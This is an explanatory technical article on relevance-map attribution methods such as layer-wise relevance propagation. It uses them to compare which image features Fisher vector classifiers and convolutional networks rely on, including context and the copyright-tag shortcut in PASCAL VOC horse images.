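# Which image features different classifier architectures rely on, as shown by relevance maps

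## Texture, shape and context, and what a relevance map shows

An image classifier is a program that scores a photograph for each label on a fixed list, such as "sheep", "boat" or "chair". A relevance map, or heatmap, assigns each pixel a number for its contribution to the score for one label. Any procedure that produces such a map is called an attribution method. Researchers use the maps to compare classifiers of different design, because two classifiers can be equally accurate while using different evidence. The comparison began around 2015 with Fisher vector classifiers, which predate deep learning, and early deep networks, and it now includes vision transformers. Researchers still disagree about whether convolutional networks, the standard design of the 2010s, rely mainly on the surface texture of objects, as many researchers long held. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards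 texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) reject this view and point to the shapes of object parts instead.

### The evidence in one photograph

In a photograph of a sheep in a field, with the photographer's name printed in a corner, several features could support the label "sheep". The fleece has a fine, curly pattern, and the outline shows a barrel-shaped body on thin legs. Most people could recognize the sheep from its head alone. The surrounding grass could also support the label, as could the name if this photographer often takes pictures of sheep.

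The curly pattern of the fleece is texture, which is fine, repeated surface pattern that does not depend on the object's outline. A small square cut out of the fleece still has it. Global shape is the outline of the whole animal, and local shape is the contours and arrangement of its parts, such as an ear or the bend of a leg. Burgert and colleagues distinguish texture from shape in much the same way. They treat colour as a separate feature, so the off-white of the fleece is neither texture nor shape.

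Context is everything in the image that is not part of the object named by the label, which here means mostly grass. An artefact is a feature that predicts the label only because of how someone collected the data. The photographer's name is an artefact because it would stop predicting the label if the pictures came from other photographers, whereas grass would keep some of its predictive value because sheep graze. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

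### Why test accuracy cannot tell them apart

Researchers usually split one pool of labelled photographs at random, train the classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the other. Any regularity in the pool therefore tends to appear in both parts. If nine in ten sheep in the training photographs stand on grass, about nine in ten in the test photographs will too, and a classifier that detects only grass will score well as long as little else in the pool stands on grass.

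In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three also work on a test set built the same way, so a perfect test score doesn't show which rule the network learned. On images where position no longer predicted class, the network's accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position. They add that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from using this shortcut. Architecture can therefore affect which evidence a classifier uses, even when the data are the same.

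Classifiers can also rely on the background of a photograph. A network that usually classifies cows correctly can fail on a cow at the beach, and a network may label green hills with no animals on them as a herd of grazing sheep. Context can still be legitimate evidence. People also react faster to an object in its expected surroundings, though their accuracy drops much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing.

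Much of the early work with relevance maps used PASCAL VOC 2007, the dataset from the 2007 edition of a yearly object recognition competition. It covers twenty classes, including sheep, boat, horse, sofa and person. According to *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, the organisers downloaded 500,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr by keyword and had annotators work through a random selection. The finished set holds 9,963 images with 24,640 annotated objects (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, 2018, *PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007)*). The annotations include bounding boxes, upright rectangles that enclose single objects, which later allowed researchers to add up the relevance on the object and off it.

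The Flickr search keywords for boats included "marina", "beach", "canal" and "lake", and those for chairs included "living room". The organisers wanted objects in everyday scenes rather than posed in the middle of the frame, but these keywords presumably also made the set strongly associate boats with water. The organisers themselves found that the set has too many Christmas and winter scenes, because Flickr returned recent pictures first and they downloaded the images in January. They used half the images for training and validation and half for testing, with each class about equally frequent in both halves. This split does not remove the water or the Christmas trees from the test images.

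For each image in VOC classification, the classifier outputs a confidence that each of twenty object classes is present. The usual measure is average precision. To compute it for "sheep", one ranks all test images by their confidence for that class and goes down the list. At each point, precision is the share of images so far that contain sheep, and recall is the share of all sheep images already found. Average precision is roughly the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. If there are two sheep images and they rank first and third, precision is 1 at the first and 2/3 at the second, for an average of about 0.83. Average precision depends only on the ranking, so a classifier that ranks sheep images first because of the grass in them still gets full credit.

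ImageNet is the larger benchmark. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly contest that began in 2010 and covers hundreds of object categories and millions of images. The version in common use has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 evaluation images. Each evaluation image has one label, and accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier gives that label the highest score.

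### How a classifier turns pixels into a score

A digital photograph is an array of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, it has 150,528 numbers. A classifier converts them step by step into features, which are numbers that rise when some pattern is present, such as an edge or a patch of curls. At the last step, it typically computes each class score by multiplying each feature by a weight, then adding up the products and a constant called the bias. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels.

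A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small learned filters at every image position. A 3 × 3 filter multiplies the pixels in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood by its weights and adds up the results, producing a grid of numbers that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer does the same to that grid. The receptive field of a unit (one value in a grid) is the part of the image that can influence it. With 3 × 3 filters moved one pixel at a time, the receptive field measures 3 × 3 pixels after one layer, 5 × 5 after two and 7 × 7 after three. Pooling steps, which merge neighbouring values, make it grow faster. It stays centred on the unit's position at every depth.

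*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which applies a transformer, the standard architecture for language, directly to sequences of image patches, without convolution. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a 224 × 224 image becomes 196 patches, and the network turns each into a vector. Self-attention then updates every vector with a weighted mix of all the vectors, using weights computed from the vectors themselves. Information can therefore pass from a patch of grass at the edge to a patch of fleece within the first block, while a CNN needs many layers to carry it that far.

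The ViT still has some preference for neighbouring pixels. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* that it always processes the 256 pixels of a patch jointly, while anything outside the patch has to arrive through attention. When they used single pixels as patches, accuracy rose slightly. On low-resolution ImageNet images, a small model reached 74.1%, against 72.9% with 2 × 2 patches. Single-pixel patches require far more computation, so larger patches remain the practical choice.

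A large receptive field lets a classifier use global shape but does not guarantee that it will, because a unit connected to every pixel can still respond only to a texture, such as that of wool.

### Gradients, propagation and perturbation

A researcher who wants a relevance map has to decide what the numbers in it should mean, and there are three common choices.

Gradient methods show how fast the classifier's score would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. *Analyzing and Validating Neural Networks Predictions* (Binder, Samek and colleagues, 2016) shows a street scene with scooters in which stretches of empty road get high gradient values for the class "scooter". These values are correct as measures of sensitivity, since painting something like a scooter onto the road would raise the score. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes the same point with a rooster behind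 yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels to fill in the rest of the bird would most probably raise the score, even though yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster.

Propagation methods divide the classifier's output score among the inputs. The best known, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the score backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to each unit's contribution. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP with the requirement that the pixel values add up to the score. Positive values mark evidence for the class, and negative values mark evidence against it. One can also add up the values within regions of an image. Binder and colleagues note that the totals for the top, middle and bottom thirds still add up to the score.

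Perturbation methods measure how the classifier's score changes when part of the image is removed. In occlusion, the classic version, one slides a grey square across the image and records how far the score falls at each position. This is the most direct of the three approaches, but it is slow. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) mention running times of up to hours for a single image. The map also depends on the size of the square. In their example, only the larger squares produced a map that concentrated on the main subject.

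Even in a linear classifier, an input's gradient and its contribution to the score can differ greatly. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, consider a score that is the sum of each input x times its weight w. The contribution of an input is x · w, while its sensitivity is the size of w (or w², depending on the variant), whatever the value of x. Suppose a "sheep" score has three inputs that measure how much wool, sheep-like outline and photographer's name an image contains. If a photograph has no name on it, the name input contributes nothing to the score, but its sensitivity is still high if its weight is large.

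| Input | Value x | Weight w (the gradient) | Contribution x · w | Fall in score when x is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wool | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Outline | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Photographer's name | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 9. Ranked by gradient, the features are name, outline, wool; ranked by contribution, they are wool, outline, name. Both rankings are correct, since adding a name would raise the score faster than anything else, but the name contributed nothing to this photograph's score. Ancona and colleagues compare using the gradient to asking where to invest the next dollar, and using contribution to asking which past investment produced the present capital. Contribution is the more natural measure of what a classifier relied on in a given image.

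In the table, hiding an input changes the score by exactly that input's contribution. Ancona and colleagues prove that occlusion and the four other methods they analyse, including LRP, give the same results on linear models. Deep networks are not linear, and on them the results differ. For example, a network might give the full sheep score whenever at least one of two tufts of wool is visible. Hiding either tuft alone then changes nothing, so occlusion with a small square marks neither, although hiding both would remove the whole score. A propagation method might give each tuft half of the score.

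Requiring the shares to add up to the score also doesn't determine what each share is. The 9 points above could be split 3, 3 and 3, or all 9 could go to the absent name, and the sum would still be correct. Even the reasonable split in the table needs a convention for distributing a bias if there is one. Bach and colleagues spread it evenly over the inputs in their linear example. A bias of −3 would then change the contributions to 5, 2 and −1, and the missing name would appear as weak evidence against a sheep. LRP narrows the choice by using the network's weights and activations, but it is still a family of rules. Separate tests are needed to check whether a given map reflects the model at all.

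### Where the evidence lies and what it is

Even a relevance map that reflects the model perfectly shows only locations. When it highlights a sheep's fleece, the viewer has to infer whether the model used the woolly texture, the off-white colour or the curve of the shoulder. High relevance along the sheep's edge might come from the whole outline, one short stretch of leg, or the contrast between pale fleece and green grass.

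In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) interpreted relevance maps for photographs of sheep. They concluded that the classifier used wool texture where relevance lay on the fleece, and the contour where it lay along the animal's border. Both conclusions are plausible, but they go beyond what the map shows. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that high-level concepts cannot be represented as an aggregation of pixels, and "the outline of a sheep" is a fair example of such a concept.

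Relevance maps distinguish some kinds of feature much better than others. Background grass and a photographer's name occupy their own pixels, so relevance there is good evidence that the classifier relies on context or an artefact. A bounding box around the object is enough to estimate how much relevance falls outside it, though only roughly, because the corners of the box also contain grass. Texture and shape occupy the same pixels, so separating them requires changing the image. For example, cutting the image into tiles and shuffling them destroys the object's outline but leaves most of its texture intact.

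## Fisher vector classifiers and tracing their decisions to pixels

Around 2010, the leading image classifiers mostly ignored how the parts of a photograph were arranged. They turned thousands of small regions into vectors, called local descriptors, combined these into one long list of numbers, and classified the list. In the simplest version, the bag of visual words, researchers sort the descriptors from the training images into a few thousand types, or "visual words", and count how often each word occurs in a photograph. Fisher vectors refine this count. Neither representation marks which regions belong to the object, so it was unclear how much of a classifier's success came from the object.

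### Object and surroundings before 2015

*The Visual Extent of an Object* (Uijlings, Smeulders and Scha, 2011) describes how these systems gradually stopped taking the object's location into account. Early versions took descriptors only at salient points, which were meant to fall on the object. Researchers then found that the number of regions mattered more than their placement, and by 2009 the best systems covered the whole image with a dense grid, including background such as water and sky.

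To find out what such a classifier used, Uijlings and his co-authors studied a bag-of-words system based on their winning entry in the 2008 VOC classification contest. Its score is a sum with one term per visual word. They divided each term evenly among the regions where that word occurred and plotted each share at its region's position. The result is a relevance map, though they did not call it that, and it came four years before layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

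In the relevance maps for boats, water and sky had a positive total, and the horizon line was consistently positive. On the boat itself, only the ropes and masts counted in favour, and the hull counted so strongly against that the boat region as a whole lowered the score for "boat". For cats, the fur was the main evidence and the outline hardly mattered. For cars, the main evidence was the roofline, wheels, lights and grille. In all classes, strongly positive and strongly negative details appeared side by side, and the evidence never covered a complete object or part.

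In a second experiment, the same team used the annotated object locations to count visual words separately for the object and its surroundings, in both training and test images. On VOC 2010, the ordinary classifier reached a mean average precision of 0.54 over the twenty classes. Separate counts for object and surroundings raised this to 0.68, and splitting the object further into border and interior raised it to 0.73. A practical classifier doesn't have these locations for its test images, so the difference measures how much accuracy is lost by mixing object and background. The visual words themselves did little to distinguish the two, since fewer than 2% of them fell on an object more than 75% of the time.

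This experiment also distinguishes the information available in the surroundings from the information a classifier uses. Uijlings and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the surroundings alone recognised many classes fairly well. The ordinary classifier recognised most classes poorly when they counted only the part of its score that came from the surroundings, though it recognised boats and bottles better from their surroundings than from the object. Surroundings mainly helped to tell furniture, animals and land vehicles from one another. They caused confusion within each group, since sofas and chairs, for example, both appear in living rooms. When the classifier was given the object's location, adding the surroundings helped little except for birds and dining tables.

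Comparing an object's border with its interior is an early version of the question of whether classifiers rely on shape or texture. For cats, cows, dogs and sheep, the interior was much more informative, and adding the border didn't help. For aeroplanes, the border alone did as well as border and interior together. The team concluded that the classifier recognised animals by their fur and rigid vehicles by their outlines and inner edges. They cautioned that small local descriptors represent outlines poorly, which may partly explain the weak result for animal borders.

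An earlier study of four classes found context unnecessary, but *What is the Spatial Extent of an Object?*, by Uijlings, Smeulders and Scha, reported that this did not generalise to VOC 2007. The later experiments show how both results could be right. The classifier learned to ignore the surroundings for classes such as bicycle, car and dog, but it did not for more than half of the classes.

Liu and Wang (2012), in *What has my classifier learned?*, used a method closer to occlusion. For a given image, they looked for small, non-overlapping regions, each of which would cause the classifier to get the image wrong if removed. They used these regions to expose bias in image databases and to predict where a classifier would fail. Users could also mark inappropriate regions for removal, which could make the classifier generalise better. Like occlusion, the method misses evidence that appears twice,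 such as two tufts of wool when either is enough for the classifier to get the image right.

Both methods applied only to particular kinds of bag-of-words classifier. Neither covered Fisher vectors, which by then were among the strongest representations available.

### From a photograph to a Fisher vector

An encoding is a method for combining an image's descriptors into a single vector. New encodings appeared so often that they became difficult to compare. In *The devil is in the details*, Chatfield, Lempitsky and colleagues (2011) evaluated several under the same conditions. According to lecture slides from Qualcomm, the "improved" Fisher vector performed best. Bach and colleagues used the software and settings from this comparison for the classifier in *Analyzing Classifiers*.

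The pipeline starts with SIFT descriptors. SIFT divides a small square region of the image into 4 × 4 cells and records, for each cell, how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions. This gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. Principal component analysis then reduces them to 80 by keeping the combinations that vary most across the training data. Computing descriptors on a dense grid with several region sizes gives an average of about 69,000 per VOC 2007 photograph.

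A Gaussian mixture model, fitted once to descriptors from the training images, describes them as K overlapping clusters, called components. Each component has a weight πₖ (roughly, its share of all descriptors), and a mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ for each of the 80 dimensions. One component might represent vertical edges and another curly wool. For a new descriptor l, the model computes soft assignments γₖ(l), the probabilities that l came from each component, which add up to 1.

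A bag of words would stop at these assignments and add them up. A Fisher vector also records how the descriptors differ from the component's mean. Each descriptor contributes three kinds of number per component:

- zeroth moment: (γₖ(l) − πₖ) / √πₖ
- first moment: γₖ(l) · (l − μₖ) / (σₖ √πₖ)
- second moment: γₖ(l) · [(l − μₖ)² / σₖ² − 1] / √(2πₖ)

Here πₖ is the component's weight. The zeroth moment is positive if the descriptor belongs more strongly to the component than an average descriptor does. The first moment shows which side of the mean the descriptor lies on and how far away it is. The second moment is positive if the descriptor lies more than one standard deviation from the mean and negative if it lies closer.

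Suppose descriptors have one dimension and a component has weight 0.25, mean 10 and standard deviation 2. Two descriptors, with values 14 and 6, each have a soft assignment of 0.8 to this component.

| Moment | Descriptor at 14 | Descriptor at 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroth | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| First | 3.2 | −3.2 | 0 |
| Second | 3.39 | 3.39 | 3.39 |

The two first moments cancel because the descriptors lie equally far from the mean on opposite sides. The second moments add up, so the vector still shows that these descriptors are more spread out than usual.

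With 80 dimensions, each component contributes 1 + 80 + 80 = 161 numbers, so a mixture of 256 components would give a vector of 41,216 numbers for a photograph of any size. The classifier averages the contributions of all descriptors to get the raw Fisher vector.

Two normalisation steps turn this into the improved Fisher vector. Power normalisation replaces each entry with the square root of its size and keeps its sign, so 4 becomes 2 and −1 stays −1. This makes a few large entries less dominant. L2 normalisation then divides the vector by its length, so every image's vector has length 1 and (2, −1) becomes (0.89, −0.45).

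The last step is a linear support vector machine for each class, which computes a score as a weighted sum of the normalised entries plus a bias. The weights are trained to separate images with the class from images without it by as wide a margin as possible.

### Why averaging discards the layout

A Fisher vector averages over local descriptors without using their coordinates, so it does not depend on where they are in the image. Cutting a photograph of a sheep into large tiles and rearranging them changes only the descriptors that straddle a cut. The Fisher vector therefore stays nearly the same, and the support vector machine cannot recover the original arrangement from it.

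Fisher vectors keep some information about shape, because each SIFT descriptor records the arrangement of edges within its own 4 × 4 cells. A short stretch of contour, such as the bend of an ear, can fit into one descriptor's region and be recognisable there, but the outline of the whole animal is too large. The design therefore favours texture and small pieces of local shape. It also weights background descriptors the same as those on the object, and a sheep that covers a twentieth of the picture supplies only about a twentieth of the descriptors.

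Many systems of the time restored some information about layout by encoding parts of the image separately. Uijlings and his co-authors, for example, counted visual words in three horizontal bands as well as in the whole image. These counts can indicate that water is at the bottom of a picture, but they are far too coarse to represent an outline.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation in a neural network

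LRP starts at the unit that produces the score f(x) for a class, such as "sheep", and gives it relevance equal to that score. It then divides each unit's relevance among the units in the layer below that fed into it, down to the pixels. The relevances in every layer must add up to f(x), a principle called conservation.

In a neural network, unit j receives a contribution zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ from each input i, where xᵢ is the input's value and wᵢⱼ the weight of the connection. It adds these up to zⱼ and applies an activation function, for instance one that sets negative values to zero. The basic rule gives each input a share in proportion to its contribution:

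Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The formula sums over j because one input usually feeds many units and receives a share of relevance from each. The activation function does not appear in the formula and affects the shares only through the relevance Rⱼ that the unit has already received. Any bias in the unit also receives a share, which one can leave out of the map or spread over the inputs.

Suppose a unit has relevance 6 and two inputs that contribute 4 and −1, for a sum of 3. The first input receives 4/3 of the relevance, which is 8, and the second receives −2, so the total is still 6. If the contributions nearly cancel, as with 4 and −3.9, the sum is 0.1 and the shares are 240 and −234. These still add up to 6, but they would swamp the rest of the map.

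In the paper that introduced LRP, Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. The ε rule adds a positive constant ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With ε = 1, the shares in the near-cancelling case fall to 21.8 and −21.3. They add up to about 0.5 instead of 6 because the stabiliser absorbs the rest. When ε is very large, the stabiliser absorbs nearly all of the relevance.

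The αβ rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. It divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and subtracts β times the relevance among the negative ones:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

Here the plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts, with their separate sums in the denominators. If a unit has inputs of both signs and no bias, the rule conserves relevance whenever α − β = 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, one of the settings that Bach and colleagues used for their deep network, the two inputs receive 12 and −6, whether the negative contribution was −1 or −3.9. The values stay bounded and add up to 6, but they no longer reflect how strong the opposing input was. (The original paper writes the rule with a plus sign and requires α + β = 1, so the same setting there has β = −1.)

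These rules apply directly to convolution, because a filter also computes a weighted sum. Max pooling passes on only the largest of several values, so that value receives all the relevance. The method requires a unit's input to be a sum of separate terms, one per input, so the attention step in transformers needs additional rules. For a colour image, the map shows each pixel's relevance summed over its three channels.

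### Backwards through the Fisher vector pipeline

LRP can be applied to any computation that can be divided into layers, even if it is not a neural network. In the Fisher vector pipeline, the layers are the pixels, the descriptors, the image-wide vector and the score. LRP traces the score back to the pixels in three steps.

The first divides the score among the entries, or dimensions, of the Fisher vector. Since the support vector machine is linear, dimension d receives its weight times its normalised value, plus an equal share of the bias. Bach and colleagues treat the two normalisations as part of the support vector machine's kernel (the function it uses to compare images), so relevance passes through them without further division.

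The second step divides each dimension's relevance among the descriptors. Let m_d(l) be the number that descriptor l contributes to dimension d, which is one of the three moments above. The descriptor's share is then its contribution divided by the sum of all descriptors' contributions, and its total relevance is the sum of these shares over all dimensions:

R(l) = Σ_d R_d · m_d(l) / Σ_l′ m_d(l′)

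If no descriptor contributes anything to a dimension, all receive an equal part of its relevance.

In the third step, each descriptor's relevance is divided evenly among the pixels of its region, and a pixel's relevance is the sum of its shares from every region that covers it. A descriptor with relevance 2.56 on a region of 16 × 16 pixels gives 0.01 to each pixel. The even division is a workaround. *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2016) explains that a descriptor compresses its region, and that the link between its numbers and single pixels is generally unclear. Dividing relevance evenly makes Fisher vector maps blurrier than those of neural networks, although the 4 × 4 cells of SIFT allow somewhat finer maps.

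The Fisher vector contains no coordinates, so the classifier never has the positions shown in the relevance map. The software that draws the map records where each descriptor came from and puts its relevance there. If the map traces the outline of a sheep, many short pieces of contour must each have raised the score. Their arrangement into a sheep cannot have contributed, because the vector would be almost the same if they were scattered over the picture.

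In the original LRP paper, Bach and colleagues first tried this kind of decomposition on bag-of-words classifiers. One artificial task was to detect whether an image contained a polygon, with or without circles nearby. Regions around polygons received positive relevance and those around circles weakly negative relevance, although the classifier had been trained without the shapes' locations. On VOC 2009 photographs, blue sky seemed to support "aeroplane", as participants in the VOC workshops had already suspected. In the maps for cats, certain fur patterns received positive relevance, as did wood and plaster with a similar texture and colour. The relevance on wood and plaster is better evidence that the classifier uses texture than relevance on a cat would be, since those surfaces do not have a cat's shape.

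### When contributions cancel

In a bag of words, contributions are counts or soft counts, so they are never negative. Each descriptor's share of a dimension therefore lies between 0 and 1, and the sum in the denominator is zero only if every contribution is zero. Neither property is guaranteed for Fisher vectors, because a descriptor below the component's mean contributes a negative first moment and one above it contributes a positive one, as in the example with values 14 and 6.

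Near-cancellation is expected because the entries of a Fisher vector are derivatives with respect to the mixture's parameters, and at the best fit these derivatives average to zero over the descriptors used for fitting. In an ordinary photograph, many sums should therefore be small compared with their individual contributions. The division in the second step still conserves relevance, but it can produce very large shares of opposite sign.

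For example, three descriptors might contribute 3, −2 and 0.1, a total of 1.1, to a dimension with relevance 2.

| Rule | Descriptor A (3) | Descriptor B (−2) | Descriptor C (0.1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stabiliser | 5.45 | −3.64 | 0.18 | 2 |
| ε = 1 | 2.86 | −1.90 | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| ε = 100 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Absolute values | 1.18 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 2 |

Without a stabiliser, descriptor A receives more than twice the available relevance. With ε = 1 about half of the total disappears, and with ε = 100 almost all of it does. Bach and colleagues also tried the alternative in the last row, which divides the size of each contribution by the sum of all sizes, here 5.1. This keeps the total at 2 and needs no constant, but it loses the sign, so descriptor B appears as support even though its contribution had the opposite sign to the other two.

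For any ε, the three shares within this one dimension keep the proportions 3 to −2 to 0.1. The stabiliser matters because a descriptor's relevance is a sum over thousands of dimensions. Suppose a second dimension also has relevance 2, but A, B and C contribute only −0.03, 0.02 and 0.02 to it. These add up to 0.01, so without a stabiliser the shares are −6, 4 and 4. Over both dimensions, A then has −0.55, B has 0.36 and C has 4.18. C ranks first and A last, even though A contributed the most and C almost nothing. With ε = 100, the totals are 0.059, −0.039 and 0.002, so A ranks first again.

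A real photograph may lose less relevance than this example, because the sums run over tens of thousands of descriptors. With ε = 100, a dimension whose contributions add up to 900 loses 10% of its relevance, while one whose contributions add up to 1 loses 99%. The rule therefore suppresses the dimensions in which the descriptors nearly cancel, where the division is least reliable.

Bach and colleagues chose ε = 100 for all their Fisher vector maps after a form of pixel flipping in which they replaced the most relevant descriptors first and recorded how far the score fell. With this value, the ordering of the descriptors is stable, but relevance is not conserved. Such a map can therefore show that the water contributed more than the hull to the score for "boat", but not that it contributed, say, 60% of that score.

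The loss is not visible in the finished map because it is common to divide all values by the largest absolute value before colouring. This step can also mislead because, as Bach and colleagues note in the original LRP paper, it assumes that at least one of the classes is present in the image. If none is, a few descriptors that would otherwise count as noise can dominate the map.

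## The 2016 comparison of Fisher vectors with a deep network

Once LRP worked for Fisher vectors, Bach and colleagues compared a Fisher vector classifier with a convolutional network on the same photographs. This comparison is the core of *Analyzing Classifiers*, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2016 (where the first author, Sebastian Bach, is listed as Sebastian Lapuschkin). They concluded that the Fisher vector classifier makes up for its lack of depth by using context, while deep networks rely on the object and ignore its context. The first claim is well supported for a few classes, but the second conflicts with the paper's own measurements.

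### Training the two classifiers

The Fisher vector classifier learned from the training half of VOC 2007, about 5,000 photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), a later analysis of the same two classifiers, gives its settings. The software computed the descriptors from greyscale images, so the classifier could not use colour. It also used a spatial pyramid, with one Fisher vector for the whole image, three for bands and four for quadrants, all joined into a single vector. This allowed the support vector machine to weight a texture differently at the bottom of the image than at the top.

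The network was CaffeNet, a convolutional network distributed with the software package Caffe and already trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Bach and colleagues gave it twenty new outputs and continued its training on VOC 2012, a step called fine-tuning. They scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and made it square by repeating the pixels at its border. They then cut five crops of 227 × 227 pixels from the square, one at each corner and one in the centre, and mirrored each, which gave ten training images per photograph and 115,300 in total. They chose not to cut out the objects using the bounding boxes, because they wanted the network to be able to use context.

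On the VOC 2007 test images, the Fisher vector classifier reached a mean average precision of 59.99% and the network reached 72.12%. The CVPR text misprints the first figure as 55.99. The twenty class values in the same table average 59.99, which is also the figure in the preprint. The network's class values average 71.76, slightly below the stated mean. The network's score comes from the centre crop alone, which Bach and colleagues also used for the relevance maps. Averaging over 12 to 35 windows per image raised the network's score to 75.9%.

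### Sheep, boats and horses

For sheep, the Fisher vector classifier reached an average precision of 49.6% and the network 74.0%. Bach and colleagues show the relevance maps for two photographs. In the Fisher vector maps, relevance lay mainly on the wool. The grass also received positive relevance, and a human face received negative relevance. In the network's maps, much of the relevance lay along the border of the sheep, and none lay on the wool, the grass or the face. Bach and colleagues attribute the network's higher precision mostly to its ability to model the exact shape of the sheep.

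The Fisher vector part of this interpretation is fairly secure. Without colour information, the classifier can only have used the pattern of the wool or small pieces of contour. Uijlings and colleagues had already found that, for a similar classifier, the interior of an animal was more informative than its border. The explanation of why the network did better is much weaker, because it is based on two photographs and Bach and colleagues did not alter the outline or the wool to see how the score would change.

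For boats, the scores were closer, at 70.9% for the Fisher vectors and 77.2% for the network. Most of the relevance in the Fisher vector maps lay on the water below the boat, while in the network's maps it lay on the boat. Maps averaged over a random sample of boat photographs showed the same difference, with Fisher vector relevance concentrated at the bottom of the image and network relevance in the middle.

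Lapuschkin and colleagues also report that boats below the horizon often received negative relevance from the Fisher vector classifier because they cover part of the water. Uijlings and colleagues had found a similar result for hulls in 2011, using a different classifier and a different way of dividing the score. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute their result partly to the spatial pyramid, which makes it easy to learn a rule such as "water texture in the lower part of the image".

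Both classifiers were also tested on a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The outline of the wreck still counted as positive evidence for "boat" in the network. The Fisher vector classifier predicted "aeroplane", and its relevance map showed strong evidence against "boat". This fits the 2016 paper's prediction that the Fisher vector classifier's accuracy would fall drastically for boats out of the water, but a single image can't show by how much.

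The two classifiers scored almost equally on horses, at 80.5% and 81.6%. In one photograph, the network's relevance lay on the horse, while nearly all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay in the bottom-left corner, where Bach and colleagues found a copyright tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the VOC challenge had overlooked these tags for many years. Lapuschkin and colleagues found them in about 20% of the horse images, all from the same online collection of horse pictures.

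This is the best-supported of the three cases, because the researchers tested it by changing the images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's score stayed almost the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. It also recognised the horse in a considerably larger share of the tagged horse images than of the untagged ones, while the network showed little difference.

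Bach and colleagues wrote in 2016 that removing the tag changed the Fisher vector map completely, whereas Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that only the relevance on the tag disappeared. Both could be right if the software divided each map by its largest value before colouring it. Removing the tag would then make the other values look much stronger even if they had not changed.

Since four in five horse images have no tag, the classifier must also have used other evidence. To find it, Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the relevance maps for each class by similarity, a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis. The Fisher vector maps for horses fell into four groups. In one, relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other competition equipment. The other two groups contained the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

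Both classifiers recognised horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector classifier had relevance on the hurdles in its maps. The network's relevance lay on the horse and the rider's knees. Most of these photographs show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and the network was very good at recognising horses in that pose. The scores alone would have suggested that both classifiers used the hurdles as evidence.

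### The outside-inside relevance ratio

To go beyond single photographs, Bach and colleagues defined the outside-inside relevance ratio, written μ (unrelated to the component means μₖ of a Fisher vector). It compares the average relevance of a pixel outside the object's bounding box with that of a pixel inside it:

μ = [(1/|P_out|) · Σ_{q ∈ P_out} R_q] / [(1/|P_in|) · Σ_{p ∈ P_in} R_p]

P_out and P_in are the sets of pixels outside and inside the box, |P| is the number of pixels in a set, and R is a pixel's relevance. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, 200 of them in the box. If the pixels in the box have a total relevance of 10 and the others a total of 12, the average relevance is 0.05 inside the box and 0.015 outside, so μ = 0.015/0.05 = 0.3. μ is 0 when all the relevance is in the box and 1 when it is spread evenly over the image.

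The table gives the average precision and μ for each class.

| Class | Average precision, Fisher vector (%) | Average precision, network (%) | μ, Fisher vector | μ, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 45.9 | 80.8 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Cat | 59.9 | 81.1 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Cow | 47.6 | 61.1 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Dog | 42.3 | 76.2 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Horse | 80.5 | 81.6 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
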